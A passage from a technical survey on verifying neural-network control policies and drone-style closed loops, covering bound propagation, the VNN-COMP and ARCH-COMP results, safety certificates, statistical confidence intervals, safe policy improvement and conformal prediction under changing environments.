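- Can the network and its environment, acting on each other in a closed loop, ever reach a bad state?
- Which inputs lead to a bad action?

Questions about single decisions are the easiest to answer, because the verifier needs only the network, a region of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs. For the drone that picks its route from a camera image, the region could contain every image that differs from a stored one by at most a small amount in each pixel. If the verifier proves that the route is the same throughout the region, changing a few pixels of the stored image by that amount can't change the route.

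### Bounds by hand

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. Suppose a very small network chooses the drone's route from the crosswind $w$, in metres per second. It has two ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, w-2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, w-6), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 1$$

The drone takes the wide route if $y$ is positive and the narrow route otherwise. The engineers want to prove that it never takes the narrow route in winds between 4 and 8 m/s.

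*Interval bound propagation* computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Here $h_1$ lies between 2 and 6, and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. The smallest possible $y$ seems to be $2 - 2 - 1 = -1$ and the largest $6 - 0 - 1 = 5$. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't rule out the narrow route.

The true range is 1 to 3. The bounds are loose because the calculation combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs at 4 m/s, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs at 8 m/s, and the wind can't blow at both speeds at once. The method is still sound, since the computed range always contains the true one, but it can fail to prove some properties that are true.

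Splitting the region brings the bounds closer to the truth:

| Wind (m/s) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Computed range of $y$ | True range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 6 to 8 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

In both halves $y$ is at least 1, which proves the requirement. With one input, splitting the range in half takes two calculations instead of one. Halving every range gives 32 boxes for five inputs and $2^{3072}$ for the 3,072 colour values of a tiny image, so verifiers of image networks need a better method.

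### Linear relaxation and branching

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Between 4 and 8 m/s the first unit's sum is always positive, so $h_1$ equals $w - 2$ exactly. The second unit switches on at 6 m/s, and two straight lines enclose its bent graph:

$$\alpha\,(w-6) \;\le\; h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 (w-4), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Substituting the upper line into the formula for $y$ gives $y \ge (w-2) - \tfrac12(w-4) - 1 = \tfrac12 w - 1$, which is at least 1 throughout the region. This proves the requirement without any splitting. The lower line works for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, but the slope affects the upper bound on $y$. The bound is 5 with $\alpha = 0$ and 3 with $\alpha = 1$, which is exact.

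*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN came first. It adjusts the slopes of all units (the "α" in its name) by gradient ascent. If the bounds remain too loose, it picks a unit that might be on or off and treats the two cases separately. In each case that unit is linear, so its relaxation is exact. The "β" stands for multipliers, much like those of the Lagrangian method, which build the extra condition ("this sum is positive") into the bounds. The verifier drops a case as soon as the bounds prove it and splits the others again. This procedure is called *branch and bound*, and graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

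Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. In practice, most input regions are small enough that many units stay on or stay off throughout, and these units don't need to be split into two cases.

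### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, the standard test case for these methods, began as a planning problem. The system warns unmanned aircraft about other aircraft and tells them which way to turn. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores for every advisory in every situation. The table was too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes replacing it with neural networks trained to approximate the scores. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table.

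Anyone can check a table entry by entry, but a network that reproduces it well on average may still give bad advice for some inputs, and simulated encounters may miss those inputs. There were 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLU units, when dedicated verifiers could handle 10 to 20 units. Checking every on-off combination of the units in one network would mean about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

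Katz and colleagues avoided most case splits by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Simplex starts from values that may violate some constraints and corrects the violations one at a time. Their verifier, Reluplex, represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for its sum and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these values along with the other violations, and splits a unit into cases only if the corrections don't work. Many units never needed correction or splitting.

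Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Some of the original queries took days, and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues used 186 of these queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three verifiers answered all of them. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

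A property fails if some input in the region produces an advisory that the property forbids. Such a failure doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the network issues new advisories as the encounter develops. Proofs about individual advisories also don't show that following them keeps the aircraft apart.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the competition's main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the problems.

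| Problem | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories of ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier with 138 million weights | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust, selected to include hard queries | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a query is. Some queries about the largest classifier allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

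Pixel changes are also a poor description of what a camera might see, because nobody can write "all images of a building in fog" as a list of inequalities. One solution is to use a second network that generates images from a few numbers and passes them to the policy. A competition problem about a taxiing aircraft uses four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. Several verifiers settled all 60 queries in this problem. A proof obtained this way covers every image the generator can produce, but not other images that a real camera might produce.

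The verifiers made mistakes. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times and α,β-CROWN once for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have no independent way to check a claimed proof. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any other tool, and received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. The problem's designers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, and warn that the rest may not expose an unsound verifier. SobolBox, which mostly samples inputs, earned full marks on two problems even though its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound.

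Rounding causes subtler errors. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a drone's computer rounds after every operation, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds. Near the boundary between two actions, a network that is safe in exact arithmetic can therefore be unsafe on the drone. The competition fixed one software version as the reference, which makes verdicts reproducible but doesn't establish which would hold on other hardware. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of producing proofs that another program can check, as certificates already allow for MDPs.

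### Listing the unsafe inputs

A counterexample is a single point, but engineers who want to repair a policy would rather know the whole set of inputs that lead to bad actions, and how large it is. Branch and bound can find this set exactly if the verifier records the result for every piece of the region, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Even if there were a fast algorithm for finding one counterexample, no known method would turn it into a fast algorithm for this problem.

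Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones. *Coverage* is the share of the unsafe inputs, by volume, that a method finds, and *error* is the share of the inputs it reports as unsafe that are actually safe.

| Policy | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision by climbing or descending | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
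| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

PREMAP uses linear relaxation and includes only inputs that it has proved to be unsafe. The other two rely on sampling. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which keeps splitting a region until samples from a piece all give the same verdict. RF-ProVe, from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, runs the network on random inputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict which inputs are unsafe, and reads off boxes in which every sample was unsafe. It then draws $n$ fresh samples from each box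 and keeps the box only if all of them are unsafe too, where

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

If less than a fraction $R$ of the box were unsafe, the probability that all $n$ samples would be unsafe would be below $R^n = \delta$. About 6,900 samples are enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of a box is unsafe. The method is fast because the number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size or number of inputs.

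Whether 90% coverage is enough depends on how the engineers use the list. It is excellent for showing where the policy needs more training, but dangerous as a list of situations to avoid, because a tenth of the unsafe inputs are missing. It is safer to list the *safe* inputs and treat all others as unsafe. Low coverage then only makes the drone more cautious than necessary. Errors in the list matter more, because each wrong entry is an unsafe input that the drone will treat as safe.

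### Shielding only where the proof fails

Corsi and colleagues reduced the computation a shield needs by using a list of input regions where the network provably acts safely, so its actions there don't need checking. Their full shield, which checked every action, made the agents' computation 31 to 40 times slower and overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions.

Their method first runs ε-ProVe to find regions that look safe. It then passes these to Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, which either proves that a region is safe or finds a counterexample. About 60,000 small unsafe regions remained for a typical agent, and searching them all at every step would itself be slow, so the method merges neighbouring regions into larger ones. Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. In flight, the shield runs only when the input lies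 in one of these regions.

The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent and were done once, before use. Afterwards the shield was active on 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. In a second task, in which a robot navigated using only its own sensors, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. For this task Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time, so the only evidence that the unshielded regions are safe comes from samples.

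### Following the closed loop

A verifier has to model the drone's motion to find out whether the drone can hit a building. It starts with a set of possible initial states, bounds the network's actions over that set, and computes a set that contains every state the drone could reach by the next decision. Repeating this gives a chain of *reachable sets*. If none of them touches a building, no flight from the initial set can hit one within the time the chain covers.

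Each of these sets is slightly too large, and the next step is computed from the whole set, including states the drone cannot reach. Suppose a drone is up to 1 metre to either side of its intended line, and at each step the network steers it back by half its offset. The true offset halves every time. A verifier that uses plain intervals records only that the offset lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds the two ranges as if they were unrelated and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its bound is 58 metres, while the true offset is at most 1 millimetre.

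The remedy is again to keep the relationship between the quantities. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes four current tools for this task. One tool, CROWN-Reach, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the motion, so it can account for the fact that the correction always points back towards the line. Some error remains because real motion isn't exactly polynomial. How this error accumulates depends on the system. If each step halves the existing offset and adds 0.1 metres of error, the total settles at 0.2 metres. If the loop instead enlarged offsets by 10% per step, the same errors would add up to 116 metres after 50 steps.

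The 12 benchmark systems in the report are small. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car that follows another. The lead car brakes, and the tool has to show that the follower keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. In another, the tool has to determine whether a vehicle with four state variables reaches its target within 10 seconds. The vehicle's initial positions span 0.05 units along each axis, and its initial angles and speeds each span 0.01. It would take four million boxes of this size to cover a range of one unit in all four variables.

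Another benchmark puts a collision-avoidance system into a closed loop. Every second, one of nine networks, selected according to the previous advisory, issues an advisory to the pilot on whether to climb or descend. The pilot can comply in more than one way, so the verification tool has to account for every permitted response. It must show that the aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, which properties of single advisories do not establish.

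Showing that the reachable sets are safe for 5 seconds doesn't prove that the drone is safe after that. The verifier can extend the result to all time if a later reachable set fits entirely inside an earlier one, because it has then already checked everything the drone can do from that point on. Otherwise, engineers need a different kind of argument to prove safety for all time.

### Certificates for continuous systems

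A *certificate* is a function of the state that satisfies a condition at every step, where the condition implies a property of the system's whole future behaviour. Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state after action $u$ in state $x$, and let $\pi$ be the policy.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ shows that the agent settles at a target state $x^*$. It has to satisfy

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x) \;\text{ for every other } x$$

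For the drone that halves its offset, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since each step divides $V$ by four. Usually the conditions hold only in some region, so the proof covers the states with $V(x) < c$, where $c is small enough that all of them lie in the region. $V$ never rises there, so a drone that starts in this set can't leave it.

A *control barrier function* $h$ shows that the agent can stay safe, whether or not it settles anywhere. It is negative in every unsafe state, and for every state with $h(x) \ge 0$ there must be an action $u$ such that

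$$h(f(x,u)) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

In continuous time the condition becomes $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ with any positive $\gamma$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. The maximum rate at which the drone may approach the boundary of the safe set therefore falls as it gets closer. For a drone that flies towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at 2 m/s², distance alone doesn't work as a barrier function, because a fast drone one metre away has no safe action left. Subtracting the braking distance fixes this and gives $h = d - v^2/4$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. At 10 metres, $h$ is 1 for a speed of 6 m/s and −2.25 for a speed of 7 m/s, so only the slower drone can stop in time.

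The same inequality can serve as a shield in continuous space. At each step, a small optimisation program finds the action closest to the network's output that satisfies the inequality. As with other shields, the policy can be any network, as long as the motion model is correct.

When gusts are random, a *supermartingale* limits the probability of an accident. It is a function $B \ge 0$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and doesn't rise on average:

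$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x') \mid x\big] \le B(x)$$

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $x_0$ is then at most $B(x_0)$, for the same reason that a shield's risk budget works. The upper-bound certificates for MDPs apply the same idea to finitely many states. Persistent gusts often make the condition impossible to meet. If $B$ may instead rise by up to $c$ per step on average, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most $B(x_0) + cT$.

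Suppose a gust after each correction moves the drone sideways by a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and buildings stand 5 metres from its intended line on both sides. With $B(x) = (x/5)^2$, the average next value of $B$ is $0.25\,B(x) + 0.0004$, so $c = 0.0004$. A drone that starts 0.5 metres off its line has $B = 0.01$. Over the forty steps its battery lasts, the chance of hitting a building is at most $0.01 + 40 \times 0.0004$, or 2.6%.

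This bound exceeds the 2% limit because of the choice of function, not because the drone is unsafe. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, $B(x) = (x/5)^4$ lowers the bound to about 0.01%, and the true risk is even lower. Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

For systems with complicated dynamics, a suitable function is hard to guess, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A learner adjusts this network, and often the policy as well, until the inequalities hold at many sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where they fail. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and continues. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. The loop may never end, either because no valid certificate exists or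 because the learner fails to find one.

When the motion isn't random, engineers can join the policy, the model of the motion and the certificate into one network, and have the verifier check whether any input makes its output break an inequality. A proof about one step of this network replaces an endless chain of reachable sets. Marzari and colleagues point out that the problem is still difficult, because the verifier must now check much of the state space rather than a small box around one input. With random gusts, the verifier also has to bound an average over all possible gusts.

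The 2026 competition included a test of this kind with a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that moves in a vertical plane, has six state variables and is controlled by a network. In each of the 80 queries, verifiers had to check the Lyapunov condition on a ring of states between two values of $V$. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved 68 queries and found counterexamples for the other 12, while no other verifier proved any. To make the queries easier for verifiers, the test's designers had replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs apply only to this approximation. Extending them to the quadrotor would require bounding the approximation error and showing that $V$ falls by more than that error could raise it.

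Another competition problem was to check learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, a size typical of what complete proofs about closed loops can handle. Three verifiers settled all 12 queries, proving half and refuting half. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also describes *falsification*, which only searches for a counterexample and is good at finding bugs. If the search finds nothing, engineers learn little about the inputs it didn't try.

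### Memory, attention and teams

All of the policies so far choose an action from the present input alone. A drone that has to infer the wind from earlier gusts needs memory, which a *recurrent* network provides through a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Whether an observation leads to a bad action now depends on these numbers too. A verifier could allow them to take any values within some range, but many combinations can't arise in a real flight. It would then report counterexamples that could never happen, such as a hidden state that records a storm and dead calm at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues note that no one has a practical way to tell which hidden states are possible. Existing methods either simplify the memory to a finite number of states or assume that the motion of the environment is known.

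Transformers, the networks behind language models, take a history of varying length as input instead of storing a summary of it. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so it isn't piecewise linear like a ReLU unit. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and took only a single image as input, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unresolved. Corsi and colleagues remark that it isn't clear how to verify a large language model at all.

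Verifying each agent in a team separately avoids state-space explosion, but it can miss failures that arise only from the agents' combined actions. For example, when two drones meet head-on between buildings, each may swerve left or right. They pass if each swerves to its own right, but collide if one swerves right and the other left. Checking each network alone would find nothing wrong, because neither swerve is unsafe in itself. According to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question when separate checks are enough to ensure that a whole team is safe.

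## Guarantees when the model is learned from data

To prove something about a drone's closed loop, engineers need a model of how the drone moves, and they usually have to estimate at least part of it from test flights. The guarantee then holds only with some level of confidence, because the flights may have gone unusually well. To work out that confidence, engineers put a margin of error on every estimated probability and carry the margins through to the final result.

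### How many flights an estimate needs

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review ways to put an interval around an estimated probability. A sound method's intervals contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence promises, whatever that rate is. The simplest sound method uses *Hoeffding's inequality*. To estimate a rate to within $\epsilon$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of error, it requires

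$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

trials. Estimating a crash rate to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence therefore takes about 106,000 attempts.

The formula requires so many attempts because it has to hold for every rate, including rates near 50%, where counts vary most. If the true rate is 1%, counts vary much less. The textbook normal approximation uses this smaller variance and gives only $2.576^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 / 0.005^2$, or about 2,600 attempts.

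The normal approximation is unsound. A drone with a 1% crash rate has a 67% chance of completing forty attempts without a crash, in which case the approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods or waste samples. They recommend the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which excludes only the rates that would make the observed count too improbable. For two crashes in forty narrow flights, its 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%.

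If the crash rate is 1%, a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval one percentage point wide takes roughly 2,900 attempts. The engineers don't know the rate in advance, so they can either plan for the worst case of 50%, which takes about 66,000 attempts, or use part of the permitted error probability on a rough first estimate and plan from that.

When no crash has happened yet, the calculation is simpler. At a crash rate of $p$, the chance of $N$ flights without a crash is $(1-p)^N$, which drops to 5% when $N$ is about $3/p$. After forty flights without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 7.2%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million crash-free flights, or 82 years at a hundred flights a day.

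### From counts to a guarantee

Suppose the drone has made 10,000 attempts from the midpoint, of which 9,000 ended in docking, 900 in a push-back and 100 in a crash. The model has five unknown probabilities, three for an attempt and two for a narrow flight, and each gets its own interval. If the engineers accept a 5% risk that at least one interval is wrong, they can allow each a 1% risk, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances (the *union bound*).

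The intervals define an interval MDP, and the sorting method described earlier finds its worst case.

| Outcome of an attempt | Count | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 100 | 0% to 2.6% | 0.76% to 1.29% |
| Midpoint again | 900 | 7.4% to 10.6% | 8.3% to 9.8% |
| Docked | 9,000 | 88.4% to 91.6% | 89.2% to 90.8% |
| **Worst-case chance of eventually crashing** | | **2.9%** | **1.4%** |

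Using Clopper-Pearson intervals on 10,000 attempts, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that at most 1.4% of flights on the wide route crash, which meets the 2% limit. The same attempts aren't enough to show that the route meets the limit using Hoeffding's inequality.

Splitting the permitted error increases the number of samples needed only modestly, even in large models. With a million unknown probabilities, each interval may be wrong with a probability of 5 in 100 million, yet Hoeffding's formula requires just 3.3 times as many samples of each action. The main difficulty is trying every action in every state that often.

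The split makes it harder to choose an interval. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) recommends a corrected version of the *Wilson interval* because it gives much tighter models than Hoeffding's inequality. But Budde and colleagues report that its coverage falls short at high confidence levels, which large models need, and for probabilities near 0 or 1, which include most crash rates.

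The chain also assumes that the engineers know which transitions are possible. Galesloot and colleagues, who build their shields this way, keep the lower end of every interval slightly above zero so that no possible transition can disappear from the model. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that intervals containing zero are harmless for simple reachability. For more general temporal requirements, such intervals let the imaginary opponent delete transitions and so change which states the agent can reach.

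### Checking the data repeatedly

Engineers often compute the intervals, find them too wide, collect more flight data and compute them again, stopping once the worst case is below 2%. This invalidates the guarantee, because each check adds another chance of error and they stop when the data look favourable.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. With the usual kinds of interval, someone who rechecks for ever will eventually, with probability 1, get an interval that excludes the true rate. Kueffner and colleagues argue that the mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of several published methods, including the LTL algorithm by Perez and colleagues described earlier.

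A simple repair is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example by giving check number $i$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$. These shares add up to 1 even if the checks never end. A *confidence sequence* usually needs fewer samples. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with

$$\Pr\big[\,p \in C_t \text{ for every } t\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

so engineers can look at the data whenever they like and stop for any reason.

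One way to build such a sequence is through betting. For each candidate rate $q$, a hypothetical gambler starts with one coin and bets on every attempt at odds that are fair if $q$ is the true rate. If $q$ is the true rate, the probability that the gambler's fortune ever reaches $1/\delta$ coins is at most $\delta$. The engineers can therefore reject $q$ if the fortune reaches 100 coins, with at most a 1% risk of error. The rates they haven't rejected form the interval.

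Kueffner and colleagues' best method applies this test directly to the expected value of the next state, without estimating each probability separately. On standard benchmark models, it needed 1.3 times as many samples on average as the best method for each model. The only earlier method they consider sound needed 50 times as many.

### How model errors grow with the horizon

The *simulation lemma* bounds the effect of an imperfect model on a policy's value without solving the model. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total difference between the true and learned probabilities of the next state, and $\epsilon_R$ the largest error in the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, the classic bound is

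$$|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi| \le \epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T \frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

where $V_\pi$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V_\pi$ its value in the learned model. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because every step can add an error, and each error affects all later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this overcounts, since the errors can eventually add up to more than the whole probability. If the two models agree on at least $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability at each step, they still agree on at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ of it after $t$ steps. This gives

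$$|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi| \le H - (1-\epsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\Big(1 - (1-\epsilon_T/2)^H\Big)$$

The table assumes correct rewards and a model that misplaces one percentage point of probability at every step.

| Steps | Highest possible value | Classic bound on the error | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

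No general bound can improve on the tighter bound, because the error can equal it exactly. This happens, for example, when an agent in reality earns 1 at every step forever, but its model gives it a 1% chance per step of falling into a state without rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently, not from sharper analysis.

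The same argument bounds errors in crash probabilities. Over the forty steps that the drone's battery lasts, an error of one percentage point per step could shift the crash probability by up to 33 points, which is far too much for checking a 2% limit. The interval MDP gave a much better answer because it accounts for the roughly 90% of attempts that end the flight at once. Where the lemma's worst case is realistic, a horizon ten times as long requires errors per step about a tenth as large, which takes a hundred times as many samples by Hoeffding's formula.

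*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, which adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. For example, a model learned from wide flights may predict those very accurately but still predict narrow ones poorly.

### Improving a policy without making it worse

*Safe policy improvement* starts from an existing policy and the records of its use. It accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one, up to a permitted loss, in every model consistent with the records. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a short proof that the permitted loss can be zero. The planner picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the old one, comparing the two within the same model. Keeping the old policy gives zero gain in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case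 gain can't be negative. If the real environment is among the consistent models, the new policy is at least as good as the old one there.

Suppose the drone currently takes the wide route, whose value is known, and the engineers are considering the narrow one. The forty narrow flights on record are too few to rule out that this route is worse, so the method rejects the change. Showing that the narrow route earns more reward would take about 4,000 narrow flights, including some 200 crashes. The drone would then switch to the route with more crashes, because "safe" in this method's name refers only to reward. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine the method with a shield. In their largest test, a maze game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it.

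The guarantee usually needs far more data than is available. A common compromise is to keep the old policy's behaviour wherever the records contain too few examples of an action. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools counts from transitions known to share the same probability, such as a slip that is equally likely on every tile. In two of the test environments, pooling achieved the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data. In the worst runs it sometimes led to larger losses, because one bad estimate affected many states. The formal guarantee was weak, so the support for the method is mainly empirical. With a threshold of 200 examples, the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895 points in a taxi task, but actual losses were much smaller.

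### Learned models with a measured error

Counting transitions doesn't work for camera images, because the drone never sees exactly the same image twice. A *latent model* uses one network to compress each image into a short description, the latent state, and another to predict the next latent state and the reward. Engineers can measure the *abstraction error*, which is how far these predictions are from what happens on real flights. Results similar to the simulation lemma then turn this error into a bound on the policy's value.

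The measurement covers only situations that the current policy encounters. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) therefore keeps each new policy close to the current one, and proves that under this restriction the policy improves at every update and converges. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives, including PPO. The high scores show that the restriction does little harm to learning, but they do not measure how tight the error bounds are.

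A low average error can also hide a serious one. If a model is right on 99% of steps and completely wrong on the rest, its average error is one percentage point, but the wrong 1% may be the docking attempts. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), which proposes agents that verify their own models, gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut. Forklifts drive there, but the training data didn't include them, so the robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe.

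### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a region around each forecast from any forecaster, such as a network that predicts where a swinging crane will be in two seconds. It doesn't require a model of the environment. The engineers run the forecaster on $n$ flights that they didn't use to train it and record its errors. For 95% coverage, they set the radius of the region to the error with rank $\lceil 0.95(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 99 flights, that is the 95th smallest error.

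The method assumes that the next flight is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the flights does not affect the probability of the data. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the radius. A poor forecaster produces large regions, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

This coverage is an average over all conditions. If 10% of flights meet gusts, the regions could contain the crane every time in calm air and only half the time in gusts. The coverage also applies to only one forecast, and a flight may need forty. The union bound limits the chance of any miss to 5% if each region has 99.875% coverage, which takes at least 799 calibration flights. If the engineers instead record only the largest error on each flight, 99 calibration flights are enough to cover a whole flight, although the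 regions become larger.

A planner that keeps the drone out of these regions changes the drone's behaviour, and this can undermine the guarantee. If the crane operator stops whenever the drone comes near, the crane will move differently from how it moved on the calibration flights.

### When the environment changes

Suppose a new building beside the dock makes the air more turbulent. Attempts now end in a push-back 27% of the time instead of 9%, and in a crash 3% instead of 1%. The wide route's true crash risk has risen to 4.1%, above the 1.4% maximum that the engineers guaranteed.

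The interval method fails because it assumes that the true probabilities are fixed, and adding new data to the old corrects the error very slowly. After another 1,000 attempts with 30 crashes, the pooled crash rate per attempt is still only 1.2%, and the upper end of its 99% interval is about 1.5%. A separate monitor can detect the change much sooner. The gambler from the betting method can serve as this monitor by betting against the old rate and restarting with one coin whenever the fortune falls below one coin. If the alarm goes off at 10,000 coins, false alarms occur on average at most once in 10,000 attempts. The table shows roughly how long detection takes if the gambler bets on the correct new rate. The last row assumes one forecast per attempt, with normally distributed errors that have doubled in size because of the turbulence.

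| What the monitor counts | Old rate | New rate | Attempts before the alarm | Crashes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1% | 3% | 700 | 21 |
| Push-backs | 9% | 27% | 68 | 2 |
| Forecasts that miss their 95% region | 5% | 33% | 24 | 1 |

Monitoring frequent, harmless events is therefore much better than monitoring crashes, as long as the change affects both. If only the crash rate changes, the drone has to crash repeatedly before anyone can be sure of the change.

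Safe policy improvement fails because the real environment is no longer among the models consistent with the records. A monitor would detect that the new policy earns less reward, but not whether the old policy would now earn more, because no flights use it. Going back to the old policy is therefore not guaranteed to help unless the engineers keep using it on some flights for comparison.

When the environment changes, a latent model's measured abstraction error becomes out of date. Prediction errors on new flights will reveal the change if the latent state captures it. But a network trained before forklifts arrived may give a corridor with a forklift the same latent state as an empty one, in which case the prediction errors will look normal until there is a collision.

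In conformal prediction, the exchangeability assumption fails, and coverage in the example drops from 95% to 67%. This is the easiest failure to repair, because the drone soon observes whether each forecast was right. Adaptive versions widen the prediction region after every miss and narrow it after every hit. If each widening is 19 times as large as each narrowing, the long-run share of misses settles at 5% even when conditions keep changing, provided the errors stay bounded. This limits only the average over time, so many of the misses may still come just after a change.

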